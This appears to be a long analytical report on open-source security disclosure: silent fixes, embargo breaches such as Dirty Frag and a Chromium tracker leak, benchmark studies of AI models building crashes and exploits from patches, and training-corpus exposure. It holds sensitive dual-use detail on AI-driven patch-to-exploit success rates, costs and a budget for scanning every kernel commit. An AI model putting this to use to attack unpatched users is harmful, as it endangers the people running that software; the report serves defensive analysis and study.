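The researchers matched messages on the public lists to commits in the repository and set aside the commits that had gone through the normal process. They searched the rest for fixes that had come through private channels. They found 29 commits from the seven months before the release of Linux 5.4 that addressed 12 vulnerabilities. Someone using this method would have had 2 to 179 days to prepare an attack before disclosure.

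A neutral commit message doesn't hide the fix from this method, because the clue is the commit's absence from the public mailing lists. Projects can't easily remove that clue later, since other people keep copies of both the lists and the repository. The method leaves far fewer commits to read, but it doesn't prove that any particular one fixes a vulnerability, because maintainers can also skip the public lists for harmless reasons.

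The kernel's new rule removes this clue for flaws found with AI, because their fixes go through the public lists like any others. But the patch also becomes visible earlier, when a developer posts it rather than when a maintainer merges it. In Parcel's case, the posting came three days before the merge. A patch posted among the hundreds of changes that kernel developers handle each day may still attract less attention than a commit that was never posted publicly for review.

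### Should a commit message mislead?

Leaving a vulnerability out of the commit message protects users only if it slows attackers more than it slows the people who deliver and install the fix. It barely slows Chrome users, because the browser downloads every update regardless of its notes. The omission matters much more when someone has to choose which fixes to adopt, as Google does for Android. Google's Android bulletins missed most of the exploitable kernel flaws that Shehada and Qian studied.

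The kernel's developers recommend installing all released changes together instead of choosing among them, because the community tests them as a whole and even the CVE team misses some important fixes. Someone who follows this advice loses nothing when a commit message is vague. But as Saini notes, large organisations with older or heavily customised software often can't upgrade or don't want to. They need to know which fixes to copy into the version they have.

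Some developers have tried to make patches harder to understand by mixing a security fix with renamed variables, reformatted code and other unrelated changes. This worked when only people read patches, because they might give up after a few thousand lines. Louis Nyffenegger (2026), founder of the security training company PentesterLab, argued in July that it no longer works, because language models can work through long patches and are increasingly good at finding the few changes that matter.

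Nyffenegger suggests that maintainers may need to disguise security fixes, for example as optimisations or routine cleanups. They could also restructure the surrounding code before the security release, or remove the whole capability that an attack depends on, which may reveal less than repairing the exact faulty line. Nyffenegger offers these as possibilities and doubts that open-source projects can solve the problem without giving up some transparency.

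Nyffenegger cites as evidence two recent cases, involving the Fastjson library and the WordPress publishing system, in which outsiders built working exploits before the original researchers published full details. In the Fastjson case, the researchers had already mentioned the flaw in public, so outsiders knew there was a flaw to find. The Fastjson case is therefore better evidence for keeping quiet about a flaw than for giving a false reason for the fix.

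A false reason in a commit message also misleads only people who believe it. If a model can compare how the program behaves before and after a change, as Nyffenegger says, it can ignore the message. Reviewers and distributors are the most likely to rely on it, and they may then decide that an "optimisation" can wait. A neutral message such as Parcel's partly avoids this problem because it is true. A distributor who reads "Check length field in parser" at least learns that the parser accepted lengths it shouldn't have.

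### Private preparation or faster public work?

Developers can keep a fix private until the release instead of publishing it in disguise. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* recommended this in 2011. It prevents attackers from reading the patch before the release. It also lets distributors test their packages in advance, so that users can install the fix on the day they learn of the flaw.

The embargo, during which a flaw is kept private, can be short. According to Openwall's records for the Linux distributors' private mailing list, three embargoes in March and April 2025 lasted 7.05 days for the mail server Exim, 6.99 days for OpenVPN and 10.19 days for the image library giflib. The list counts the embargo from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The Linux kernel's team therefore strongly recommends waiting until maintainers have accepted a fix before contacting the distributors,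 so that writing the fix doesn't use up the embargo.

Emily Fox of Red Hat, which sells a Linux distribution, defends coordinated disclosure in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026). Fox argues that disclosure still needs a process based on human judgement and trust, even though AI finds flaws and creates exploits quickly. An outsider ended the Dirty Frag embargo early without breaking any promise, which shows how fragile that trust can be. People inside the process also make mistakes. In October 2026, a company apparently sent several unfixed kernel flaws to a public mailing list, according to Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026).

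Supporters of developing fixes in public argue that it produces better ones. A small private group is more likely to overlook a legitimate use of the code and has fewer machines to test on. Rudra describes several parts of the kernel where automated tests run on each posted fix and maintainers wait for them to pass. An automated reviewer called Sashiko also examines patches on the lists. A fix submitted privately misses these checks at first and then goes to the public lists anyway. If a hurried private fix is wrong, users must wait for a second one, and by then the flaw's location is public.

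The case for fixing flaws in public is strongest when a project can release quickly and its users update automatically. Chrome increasingly meets both conditions. The kernel meets the first, but its fixes then pass through distributors and phone manufacturers that its developers don't control. Publishing early can still help those users if attackers already know the flaw, because distributors can't begin adapting a fix they haven't seen. If attackers don't know it, early publication gives them the same information as the distributors, who still have to test the fix on millions of phones before attackers' targets are protected.

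### Early fixes for paying members

Several companies now offer fixes to selected organisations before the public receives them. Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, launched a coalition called Athena in June 2026 with members including Cisco, Docker and JPMorganChase. Members submit undisclosed flaws through an encrypted portal and choose how long the embargo lasts. Chainguard removes duplicates, works out which versions are affected and gives members repaired software before disclosure. At launch, it reported more than 20,000 findings and over 2,000 patches across 500 projects. Three weeks later, it reported that it had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities.

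IBM and Red Hat announced a similar project, Lightwell, in May with a commitment of $5 billion. It adapts fixes to the older versions that customers already run, so they don't have to upgrade. At launch, the companies restricted its most exclusive tier to financial services.

The companies reason that someone can turn a public patch into a working exploit within hours, so immediate publication helps attackers more than defenders. If so, giving a bank the fix a week early protects its customers without obviously harming anyone else, provided this doesn't delay the public fix. But members whose own systems are already safe may feel less urgency about publishing. Each additional member also gives more people access to the repaired software, which they can compare with the old version to find the flaw, just as outsiders can with public releases.

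Saini considers the companies' reasoning "not obviously wrong" but objects that organisations able to pay are protected first, even though volunteers wrote the software for everyone. Red Hat has promised to submit Lightwell's fixes to the original projects, which would keep the fixes from staying private permanently. No company publishes the two figures that would show whether such promises work, namely how long the public project waits after members receive a fix and what share of the findings ever leads to a public repair.

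## How do details of unfixed flaws reach public trackers and mailing lists?

A project that prepares its fix in private also has to keep the original report private. The report usually helps an attacker more than a patch does, because it explains the flaw in words and often comes with a proof of concept. If the report becomes public before a fix exists, users can't protect themselves by updating.

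### How a restricted tracker entry works

Each entry in an issue tracker is a web page with a number, a title, a description, attached files, comments and a status such as "open" or "fixed". Developers can restrict an entry so that only certain people can see it, typically the reporter, the security team and the developers working on the fix. This protects the details only if someone restricts the entry from the start and the restriction isn't lifted too early.

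The reporter normally makes an entry private by marking it as a security bug or using a separate form. People who don't realise that a bug is a vulnerability have no reason to do this. Suppose that on 12 January 2026, seven weeks before the researcher's report, a user of Parcel notices that the library crashes on a message from an old mail server. The user opens an ordinary public entry called "Crash on long message" and attaches the message so that the maintainers can reproduce the problem. The maintainers take it for a compatibility bug and put it aside.

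From that day, anyone can download an input that triggers the flaw. This makes the January entry the first public trace, rather than the 24 March patch, and lengthens the pre-disclosure window from 21 days to 92. An attacker would still have to notice the entry among the other crash reports, just as they would have to notice a silent fix.

A maintainer who later realises that a public tracker entry describes a security flaw can restrict access to it, but many trackers email each new entry to everyone who follows the project, and those people keep their copies. Restricting the entry can also attract attention, because a public entry that becomes private probably concerns security.

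Projects also have to decide when to lift a restriction. An automatic rule, such as Chromium's rule of opening entries 14 weeks after they are marked as fixed, saves a lot of work but depends on that status being correct. If a developer marks the wrong entry as fixed, or a repair covers only part of the problem, the tracker will eventually publish details of a flaw that attackers can still use.

### The Chromium report that opened too early

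Lyra Rebane, the independent researcher who found the flaw that Chromium's tracker exposed in May 2026, had privately reported it to Google in late 2022. Any website could use the flaw to keep a connection to a visitor's browser open, in some browsers even after the computer restarted. An attacker could then watch some of the visitor's browsing, route traffic through the browser or make many browsers flood another site with requests. The attacker would have needed a second flaw to take over the computer.

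Google rated the flaw S1, its second-highest severity class, and two Chromium developers called it serious in the tracker entry, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Publishes Exploit Code Threatening Millions of Chromium Users*. It still went unfixed for more than three years.

The tracker made the entry public on 20 May, after a developer had marked it as fixed on 12 February, according to devtake. Rebane assumed that Google had finally repaired the flaw, but soon learned that it hadn't. Google made the entry private again, but archived copies survived.

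Google did not immediately answer Ars Technica's question about how and why this happened. The dates fit devtake's explanation that the restriction expired automatically, since the entry opened 97 days after it was marked "fixed", one day short of 14 weeks. The dates don't show why a developer thought the flaw was fixed. Running the attached exploit against the current browser before opening the entry would probably have exposed the mistake.

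Accounts also differ on how long Google had known. The Ars Technica article gives both "late 2022" and 29 months, but 29 months before May 2026 is December 2023. HotHardware's *Millions of Chrome and Edge Users Exposed To Alarming Exploit* gives 46 months since the discovery, which would place it in July 2022. If the flaw was reported to Google in late 2022, which is consistent with that discovery date, Google had known for about three and a half years.

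Rebane said using the published code would be "pretty easy", although assembling a large network of browsers would take more work. Neither account describes an actual attack. HotHardware inferred from the extra work required that attackers had most likely not used the code yet. It added that they might have known about the flaw before Google published it.

### How the Dirty Frag embargo broke

Patches for both Dirty Frag flaws had already been on a public mailing list for a week when some people thought that someone inside the embargo had leaked the flaws in May 2026. The timeline below combines dates from Help Net Security and from *How a Linux Kernel Embargo Failed in Public View* (2026), a reconstruction by the security company Reconix.

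| Date (2026) | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Hyunwoo Kim reports one flaw to the kernel's security team | Kim posts a patch for it to the kernel's networking list |
| 30 April | Kim reports the other flaw, and Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same one nine hours later | Kim posts a patch for it |
| 4 May | | Chen posts a different repair, which maintainers later adopt |
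| 7 May | Kim tells the Linux distributors' private list | Maintainers merge Chen's repair, an outsider publishes an exploit, and Kim publishes both flaws |
| 8 May | | The repair reaches the main kernel |

A patch's description must explain the bug well enough for reviewers on the public list to check the fix. Reconix therefore argues that the embargo only ever protected Kim's exploit code, not knowledge of the flaws. The distributors, who had to build and test new packages, learned of the flaws through their private list a week after any reader of the networking list could have spotted them.

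SiCk derived the exploit from the merged commit, described doing so as standard practice once a security fix is in a public repository, and apologised to Kim for undermining the work. SiCk told iTnews that the breach was accidental and that no AI was involved in finding the flaw. Sam James, a developer of the Gentoo distribution, welcomed the correction in a reply to SiCk and added that the episode showed how quickly people now turn fixes into exploits.

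The date of the commit is less certain. Kim dates it to 5 May in a message quoted by Schaumann (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, while Reconix says maintainers merged it on 7 May. Both dates may be right, because a commit keeps its original date even if a maintainer publishes it later.

Kim attributed the breach only to "an unrelated third party", and The Record's *Dirty Frag Linux kernel hit by second major bug* reported that the person's identity was unknown. SiCk claimed responsibility for "at least one" of the exploits in circulation, so someone else may have published others. But iTnews treats SiCk's publication as the breach, and the date and content of that publication match Kim's description.

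SiCk's exploit used only one of the two flaws. Kim had agreed in advance to publish everything if an outsider revealed the problem, and did so after consulting the distributors' maintainers. Publication gave defenders one reliable description instead of fragments, and Reconix considers it the better of two bad options. It also gave attackers a working exploit that used the second flaw, which was still unfixed.

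### Six reports sent to public lists

The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company Trend Micro, collects vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to the developers responsible. According to *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026), it sent six reports to maintainers and public mailing lists on 20 and 21 October 2026. Five concerned the Linux kernel, and the sixth concerned ConnMan, a separate program that manages network connections. Slashdot described this as an apparent accident in which reports meant for the kernel's private security list went to its public one.

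The most urgent report, ZDI-CAN-33367, came with a working exploit. The flaw had no CVE number and no merged fix, and it let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. TuxCare, a company that supports Linux systems, confirmed that the exploit worked on versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu. By 23 October AlmaLinux was testing patched kernels but had not yet released them to users.

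The flaw was in a part of the code that the Dirty Frag repair had missed. Kim had already written in May, in the message that Schaumann quotes, that this repair had accidentally activated another flaw for about nine days. A public repair can therefore lead researchers and attackers to nearby code that still has flaws.

Two of the other reports had higher severity scores, at 9.0 on the standard ten-point CVSS scale. Both concerned flaws in ksmbd, the kernel's file-sharing server. The Hacker News' *Two CVSS 9.0 Linux KSMBD RCE Flaws Disclosed on Public Mailing Lists* (2026) reported that neither flaw had a fix in the main kernel. According to Mascellino, one let an attacker without an account read some of the kernel's memory and crash the machine, while the other required a specialised network interface and a shared folder that the attacker could write to.

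ZDI-CAN-33367 had a severity score of only 7.8, but its working exploit made it more dangerous in the short term than flaws with higher scores. A flaw in a VMware graphics driver scored 8.8, but only its title was public. The security company Sysdig advised administrators to set priorities by the components they run instead of by these scores.

Sysdig knew of no attacks using any of the six flaws when it published its analysis on 24 October. That was only three or four days after the messages went out, so the analysis shows little about what attackers did later.

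Someone who sends exploit code to a public mailing list by mistake can't take it back, because the list delivers it to every subscriber and to independent archives. On a bug tracker, administrators can at least restrict access to the page again.

### PHP2Shell and the limits of blaming a leak

In October 2026, details of two critical flaws in PHP, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, also became public before the fix. The flaws let a stranger run code on a web server. About 70% of websites whose server-side language is known use PHP, according to figures cited in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026).

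The PHP team had kept the fixes private and given them to Linux distributions in advance. The team scheduled the release for 21 October at 14:00 UTC in *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026), a post on the project's news page. It reserved the right to release sooner if details became public or attacks began.

On 20 October a user called petecooper posted the flaws' CVE numbers on Hacker News, a discussion forum. In the post, which has since disappeared, petecooper wrote that the flaws affected versions as far back as PHP 5 and could let attackers take over servers. The post gave the disclosure date as 22 October, a day later than the PHP team had scheduled, and rated both flaws at the maximum severity of 10.0, while the PHP team rated them 9.2. The 10.0 matches the rating that OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) attributes to the security company watchTowr.

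Poireault warned that even a list of affected versions can help attackers. They can infer from it that the flaw is in code old enough to be in all those versions. The list still reveals much less than the Zero Day Initiative's exploit or Dirty Frag's patches did, because attackers have to search a large program for the faulty lines.

The first known attack attempt came three days before petecooper's post. Amazon recorded it four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the initial attempts to 17 October. The attacker may have found the flaws independently or learned of them from someone who had the patches early, but the recorded attempt doesn't show which.

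Further exploitation attempts followed soon after the leak. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies saw some before the patches were released. OffSeq, which runs decoy servers that record attacks, saw a request resembling an exploit at 21:57 UTC on 20 October, about 16 hours before the patches. The leak may have prompted it, but the decoys couldn't show where the sender had learned of the flaw or whether the request would have worked on a real server. A different kind of attempt first reached the decoys at 16:21 UTC on 21 October, more than two hours after the scheduled release.

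By 22 October, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*. Six days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government. The patches and a detailed advisory were public by then, so these break-ins are not evidence that the forum post helped attackers.

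Dirty Frag has the clearest link between early exposure and an exploit, because SiCk said which commit the exploit came from. SiCk, a researcher, credited Kim and published the work openly, but anyone could then use the code. The Chromium and Zero Day Initiative exposures made working exploits public, which made attacks easier, though accounts from those weeks don't link either exposure to a victim.

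### How often does this happen?

These cases are known because somebody noticed them, so they can't show how common early exposure is. The vulnerability databases don't show this either. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's count of flaws disclosed before a patch includes deliberate disclosures and misses flaws that appeared in ordinary bug reports before anyone recognised them as security flaws.

For a better estimate, a researcher could trace each disclosed flaw back to its earliest tracker entry or mailing-list message and measure the time from then until disclosure. The researcher would have to know when each entry became public, which may be long after its creation. Rebane's report dates from 2022, but outsiders could not read it until 20 May 2026. A study that used the creation date would wrongly count more than three years of public exposure before that day. Conversely, if maintainers restrict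 an entry after a week in public, a researcher who visits later will find a private page and may never count that week.

### Closing a page does not recall its copies

A crawler that estimates a page's age from the date at the top will treat Rebane's report as more than three years old on the first day anyone could read it. A rule that admits only old material would then let the report through immediately. The rule would need to use the date the page became public, and the simplest evidence of that is the date the crawler first successfully fetched the page.

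A crawler may miss a tracker entry that is public only briefly, but closing the entry quickly helps much less once someone has copied it. Suppose an entry is public for 6 hours and a crawler visits the tracker once every 30 days, at a random time. The chance that it visits while the entry is public is 6 in 720, or 1 in 120. If a reader saves the entry to an archive site that the same crawler visits every month, and the copy stays there, the crawler will almost certainly collect it within a month.

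News reports also copy details of flaws. The Slashdot page about the Chromium flaw quotes several paragraphs from Ars Technica, which identify the faulty part of the browser, and readers added their own comments below. The page reveals less than the exploit code, but it stays public after Google closes its tracker entry. Exploits can also spread through code hosting sites. SiCk published one on GitHub, where builders of training data collect code.

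Anyone building a training corpus has to remove archived copies separately, because their web addresses differ from those of the originals. Deleting every page from Chromium's tracker would still leave archived copies of its reports and any articles that quote them.

Even so, a copied report may be out of date before a model that learned from it reaches users. Developer Greg Dahlman pointed out, iTnews reports, that embargoes of at most 14 days are far shorter than a large model's training cycle. Dirty Frag became fully public eight days after its first patch appeared on the networking list, while the release lags calculated earlier were at least 75 and 129 days. But the Chromium flaw had gone unfixed for more than three years when Google exposed it, and a copied report of a flaw that takes so long to fix could still describe a working attack when the model is released.

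## How quickly can a public fix be turned into an attack?

To attack users through a public fix, an attacker has to notice the fix, work out what the flaw was and find an input that triggers it. The attacker then needs an exploit that uses the flaw to do something useful, such as read private files or run their own code. Published times usually cover only some of these steps.

### Automatic exploits in 2008

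In 2008, Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tested software that derived exploits from patches for five Microsoft programs (*Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*). The software compared the old and new versions of each program, looked for checks that Microsoft had added, and calculated inputs that would fail them. It didn't need source code or an advisory, but it handled only fixes that add a missing check, as Parcel's does. If Parcel's maintainers had instead enlarged the 64-byte space, the software would have had no new check to find.

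The whole process took between 28 seconds and a little over six minutes per program, not counting failed attempts. None of the method's three variants worked on all five programs.

Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke a chosen safety rule as an exploit. One of their exploits read protected files on a web server, and another froze the computer. The other three at first only crashed a program, and the researchers had to launch them repeatedly before one took control. In *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (2008), Errata Security objected that the researchers had automated only one of the many steps a working exploit requires, and only in certain cases. That objection fits the three crashes, but reading protected files is already a successful attack.

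The researchers concluded that defenders should assume anyone with a patch also has an exploit. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of computers to check for a new Windows update. The researchers suggested sending out encrypted patches and later releasing the key to everyone at once. This would not protect a project whose fix is already in a public repository.

Later exploit generators were still limited. In *PhD Thesis*, Heelan judged that the designs common before 2016 were unlikely to extend to more complex flaws or to software with modern defences.

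### What AI models can build from a fix

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports a much higher success rate from an early experiment, in which an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws, while GPT-3.5 and commercial scanners exploited none. All of these flaws had already been disclosed, so the experiment doesn't show what someone could do with a commit before the advisory appears.

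Two studies from 2026 come closer to that situation. In *Patch-to-PoC*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the commits that fixed 100 Linux kernel flaws. Each agent could read the kernel's code and test its ideas on a virtual machine running the version from just before the fix, but had no internet access. Human researchers had already exploited all 100 flaws in a Google contest.

Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, tested Anthropic's own models on 18 fixes to the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The models received the code change, the name of the component and Mozilla's severity rating, but not the regression test or an advisory. A second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel. Windows source code is private, so the models received the old and new compiled programs, along with Microsoft's advisory.

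| Test | Information supplied | Best model | Result | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, Pu and colleagues | Commit with its message | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 56 of 100 crashes | 12 minutes per success on average | $2.49 per success on average |
| Linux, Pu and colleagues | Commit without its message | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 39 of 100 crashes | | |
| Firefox, Xiao and colleagues | Code change, component, severity | Claude Mythos Preview | 14 of 18 crashes, 8 exploits | First crash in 12 minutes, first exploit in just under an hour, all 8 in about 12 hours | |
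| Windows, Xiao and colleagues | Compiled programs and advisory | Claude Mythos Preview | 18 of 21 crashes, 8 exploits | First crash in 31 minutes, all 18 within six hours | About $2,200 for the crashes, $15,700 for the exploits |

The models worked without human help during the runs, but people had selected the fixes and built the test systems. The Linux test counted a crash as success and did not require an exploit. Its cost of $2.49 excludes failures. With those included, the first run cost about $402, or $7 per reproduced flaw.

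The drop from 56 to 39 successes suggests that commit messages help attackers. But 13 of the 100 messages didn't acknowledge that anything could go wrong, which makes them the closest match to a silent fix. The model reproduced six of the 13 corresponding flaws with the messages and six without them. The sample is small, but it suggests that a bland message like Parcel's gives attackers less help without making the flaw safe.

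Some fixes did mislead the models. Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that no version of their system had reproduced, and found that the model had misunderstood the cause of eight. In one of these, the patch and its message named one kind of object in memory, but the damage occurred in a related object that neither mentioned. This gives some support to Nyffenegger's suggestion that a repair made away from the faulty line may reveal less. But the model, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, is about a year old, and newer models may make this mistake less often.

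In the Firefox test, building an exploit was much harder than causing a crash. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic sells to the public, triggered 11 of the 18 flaws but built only two exploits. Anthropic had turned off the safeguards on its public models for the test, so an ordinary customer might have achieved less.

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners, and its ability to build exploits was one of the main reasons, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). But four months after partners received it, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which anyone can download and run. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI's role in finding and fixing flaws, cites an Anthropic comparison in which GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. It also cites a test by the research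 institute Epoch AI, in which GLM-5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases from the information that was public when each came out. That information can include an advisory, so this test is weaker evidence than Anthropic's Firefox test about attacks built from a commit alone.

The Windows results show that hiding the source code isn't enough to prevent an exploit, though they don't cover the pre-disclosure case, because Microsoft publishes the patch and the advisory on the same day. They also cast doubt on forecasts of which flaws attackers will use. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them. It built a full exploit for one that Microsoft had rated unlikely. Administrators who use these ratings to decide which updates can wait may therefore delay the wrong ones.

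### Faster than the release

If someone needs *e* days to build an exploit from a commit and the patch gap is *g* days, they can attack for *g* − *e* days before the fix ships. The median gap for the Firefox fixes was 19 days, so an attacker who needed 12 hours would have 18.5 days to attack, while one who needed a month would finish after the release. It used to be common for exploits to take that long. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

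Shorter patch gaps still limit the damage, but they no longer reliably close before an exploit is ready. The Chrome fix described earlier was public for at most six days before its release, which is more than enough time for a model that can write an exploit in hours.

Skilled people can also build an exploit from a public fix before the patched version is released without using AI, as researchers did with Chrome in 2019 and 2021. AI mainly increases the number of fixes that one person can work on. Mythos Preview's eight Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each, and the models can work on many patches in parallel.

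### From a test system to a victim

The Firefox times come from the fastest of three attempts on each flaw. When Xiao and colleagues ran 50 attempts per flaw, Mythos Preview triggered seven of the 18 flaws every time, while Opus 4.8 did so for only one. An attacker can repeat the work privately, so an unreliable model mostly makes the attack slower and more expensive. But Pu and colleagues found that repetition helped only up to a point. A second run raised their total from 56 flaws to 63 and a third raised it to 64, but further runs added nothing. Flaws that depend on the exact timing of two events were the hardest. The model reproduced 29% of these and 64% of the others.

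An exploit's reliability matters more in a real attack than in a test, because a failed attempt may crash the victim's program and alert someone. The researchers' graders checked that each exploit worked on a prepared machine, but not whether it would work on thousands of computers with different settings.

The Firefox exploits also ran against the JavaScript engine on its own rather than the whole browser. An attacker would still have to escape the browser's sandbox. In the Windows test, the model could already run programs as an ordinary user, access that a real attacker would first have to gain.

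Attackers can sometimes fill these gaps by combining flaws. To take over a Windows computer through Firefox, an attacker could pair any suitable browser exploit with any suitable kernel exploit. Mythos Preview's eight of each give 64 possible pairs. Many might not work, because the sandbox can block access to the faulty part of the kernel, and the victim must lack both fixes. The attacker would also have to adapt the browser exploits, which the model built on Linux. Still, a steady supply of exploits for each layer makes a working pair easier to find.

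Both studies gave the models a change already known to fix a security flaw, whereas a real attacker has to find it among ordinary changes. One option is to try every commit. A failed attempt in the Linux test cost $5.96 and took 29 minutes on average, so trying the main Linux kernel's 200 or so daily commits would cost about $1,200 a day, or $435,000 a year, and would keep four test systems busy around the clock. A government could afford that, but many criminals could not. Using software to discard unlikely commits first would make it cheaper.

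This budget would buy crashes rather than exploits, many of them from harmless bugs. The success rates would probably also be lower, because the Linux test included only flaws that people had already exploited. An attacker with a working exploit would still have to find vulnerable computers, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### Do real attackers watch commits?

Mozilla has mentioned outsiders watching Firefox's commits. But the clearest accounts of someone building an exploit from a commit before release or disclosure come from researchers who announced it, as in the Chrome cases and Dirty Frag. Criminals have no reason to announce that they did this, and evidence from a victim's computer may show the attack but not how the attacker learned of the flaw.

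Attackers have exploited flaws after the main Linux kernel received a fix but before users did. Pu and colleagues cite Google Project Zero's 2023 analysis of an Android exploit used in real attacks. The timing doesn't prove that the attackers read the commit, because they may have found the flaw before anyone fixed it.

Statistics on the speed of attacks don't answer this either, because they measure time from too late a point. Google's Mandiant measures the mean time from a patch to the first observed attack. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, this fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. If the measurement starts when the patch is released, the average doesn't distinguish attackers who used a commit before the release from those who found the flaw independently, because both add negative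 numbers.

The average can also be negative when most attacks come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit eight flaws 10 days after the patch and two flaws 60 days before it. The mean is −4 days, although eight of the ten attacks followed a patch. Mandiant's figure can therefore fall because attackers use more zero-days, or use them for longer, even if nobody has become faster at turning a patch into an exploit.

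Other measures use the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which adds a flaw once it has reliable evidence of an attack. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from a flaw's CVE record to its listing, counting only flaws listed within 90 days. The median was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. Between 24% and 30% of these flaws were listed on or before the day their record appeared.

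The security company Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* uses the same catalogue and reports that the median fell from 8.5 to 5 days and the mean from 61 to 28.5. This result may differ from that of Lbath and colleagues because the two include different flaws. If every flaw had been listed within 90 days, a median of 8.5 days would allow a mean of at most about 49 days, halfway between 8.5 and 90. Rapid7's mean of 61 must therefore include flaws that CISA listed more than 90 days after publication. Fewer of these late listings would lower Rapid7's averages without changing Lbath and colleagues' measure.

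Both measures count only the small minority of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Rapid7 found confirmed exploitation for about 0.8% of the disclosures it counted in 2025. Both measures also depend on when CISA learned of an attack, which can be well after it began.

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. This made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave them no new capability. It also found that the attacks were easy to detect and that ordinary security practice could have prevented nearly all of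 them. Its examples were forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, not flaws revealed by recent commits.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that experts were not yet seeing exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations for why their own figures did not change. Defenders may be coping with the extra flaws, or attackers may not yet be using AI at scale or in ways that the catalogues record.

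The CISA figures for 2026 cover only records published up to mid-July. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, the first downloadable model with abilities close to those of Mythos Preview, in August, and the NCSC's rise began in September. The stable median therefore can't show whether attackers have since started using such models on new commits.

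## Does it matter whether a model was trained on this material?

An attacker who has found a security fix can paste it into a model's prompt, much as Pu and colleagues gave their agents Linux commits. What the model learned in training matters when the attacker hasn't found the fix and the model supplies it from memory. For this to harm anyone, four conditions must hold:

1. A crawler collects the item, such as a commit or a bug report, before the training cutoff.
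2. The model retains enough of it to give the useful detail when someone asks.
3. Attackers can still exploit the flaw when the model comes out.
4. The model's memory gives attackers something that a live search wouldn't.

If any of these fails, leaving the item out of the training data doesn't protect anyone from that flaw.

Crawlers probably collect much of this material. Anthropic describes the training data for Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix that includes public information from the internet. Outsiders can't check whether the mix contains a particular commit or tracker entry, but public repositories are an obvious source for a model that writes code.

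### How much exposure is left at release?

Call the exposure window *W*, the item's age at the training cutoff *a*, and the release lag *L*, all in days. When the model comes out, attackers have

*W* − *a* − *L*

days left before most users are safe. If the result is zero or less, the item has expired. The table shows the best case for an attacker, in which the item becomes public on the day of the cutoff, so *a* is zero.

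| Flaw | Exposure window | Left after a 180-day lag | Left after a 63-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix that reaches users after a 15-day patch gap | 15 days | None, expired 165 days earlier | None, expired 48 days earlier |
| Parcel's flaw | 83 days | None, expired 97 days earlier | 20 days |
| Kernel fix that takes 181 days to reach a phone | 181 days | 1 day | 118 days |
| Silent fix that users install only after disclosure, 756 days later | 756 days | 576 days | 693 days |
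| Flaw left unfixed for three years | 1,095 days | 915 days | 1,032 days |

Most items will be older than this at the cutoff. Suppose that flaws with the same window *W* become public at a steady rate. At the cutoff, attackers can still use the flaws that became public in the previous *W* days. When the model is released *L* days later, they can use only those from the last *W* − *L* days before the cutoff. Of the flaws usable at the cutoff, a 180-day lag leaves none of those with a 15-day window, less than 1% of those with a 181-day window, and 84% of those that stay unfixed for three years. A corpus could therefore contain thousands of Chrome fixes that are useless to attackers by release, and a few old flaws that they can still use.

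Release lags vary considerably, even between models from the same company. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a training cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* gives 8 September as the model's launch date on Amazon's cloud service. The table compares these models with the two discussed earlier. Anthropic gives only the month of each cutoff, so the lags for its models are known only to within a month.

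| Model | Cutoff | Release date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 75 to 105 days |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 129 to 159 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 63 to 92 days |
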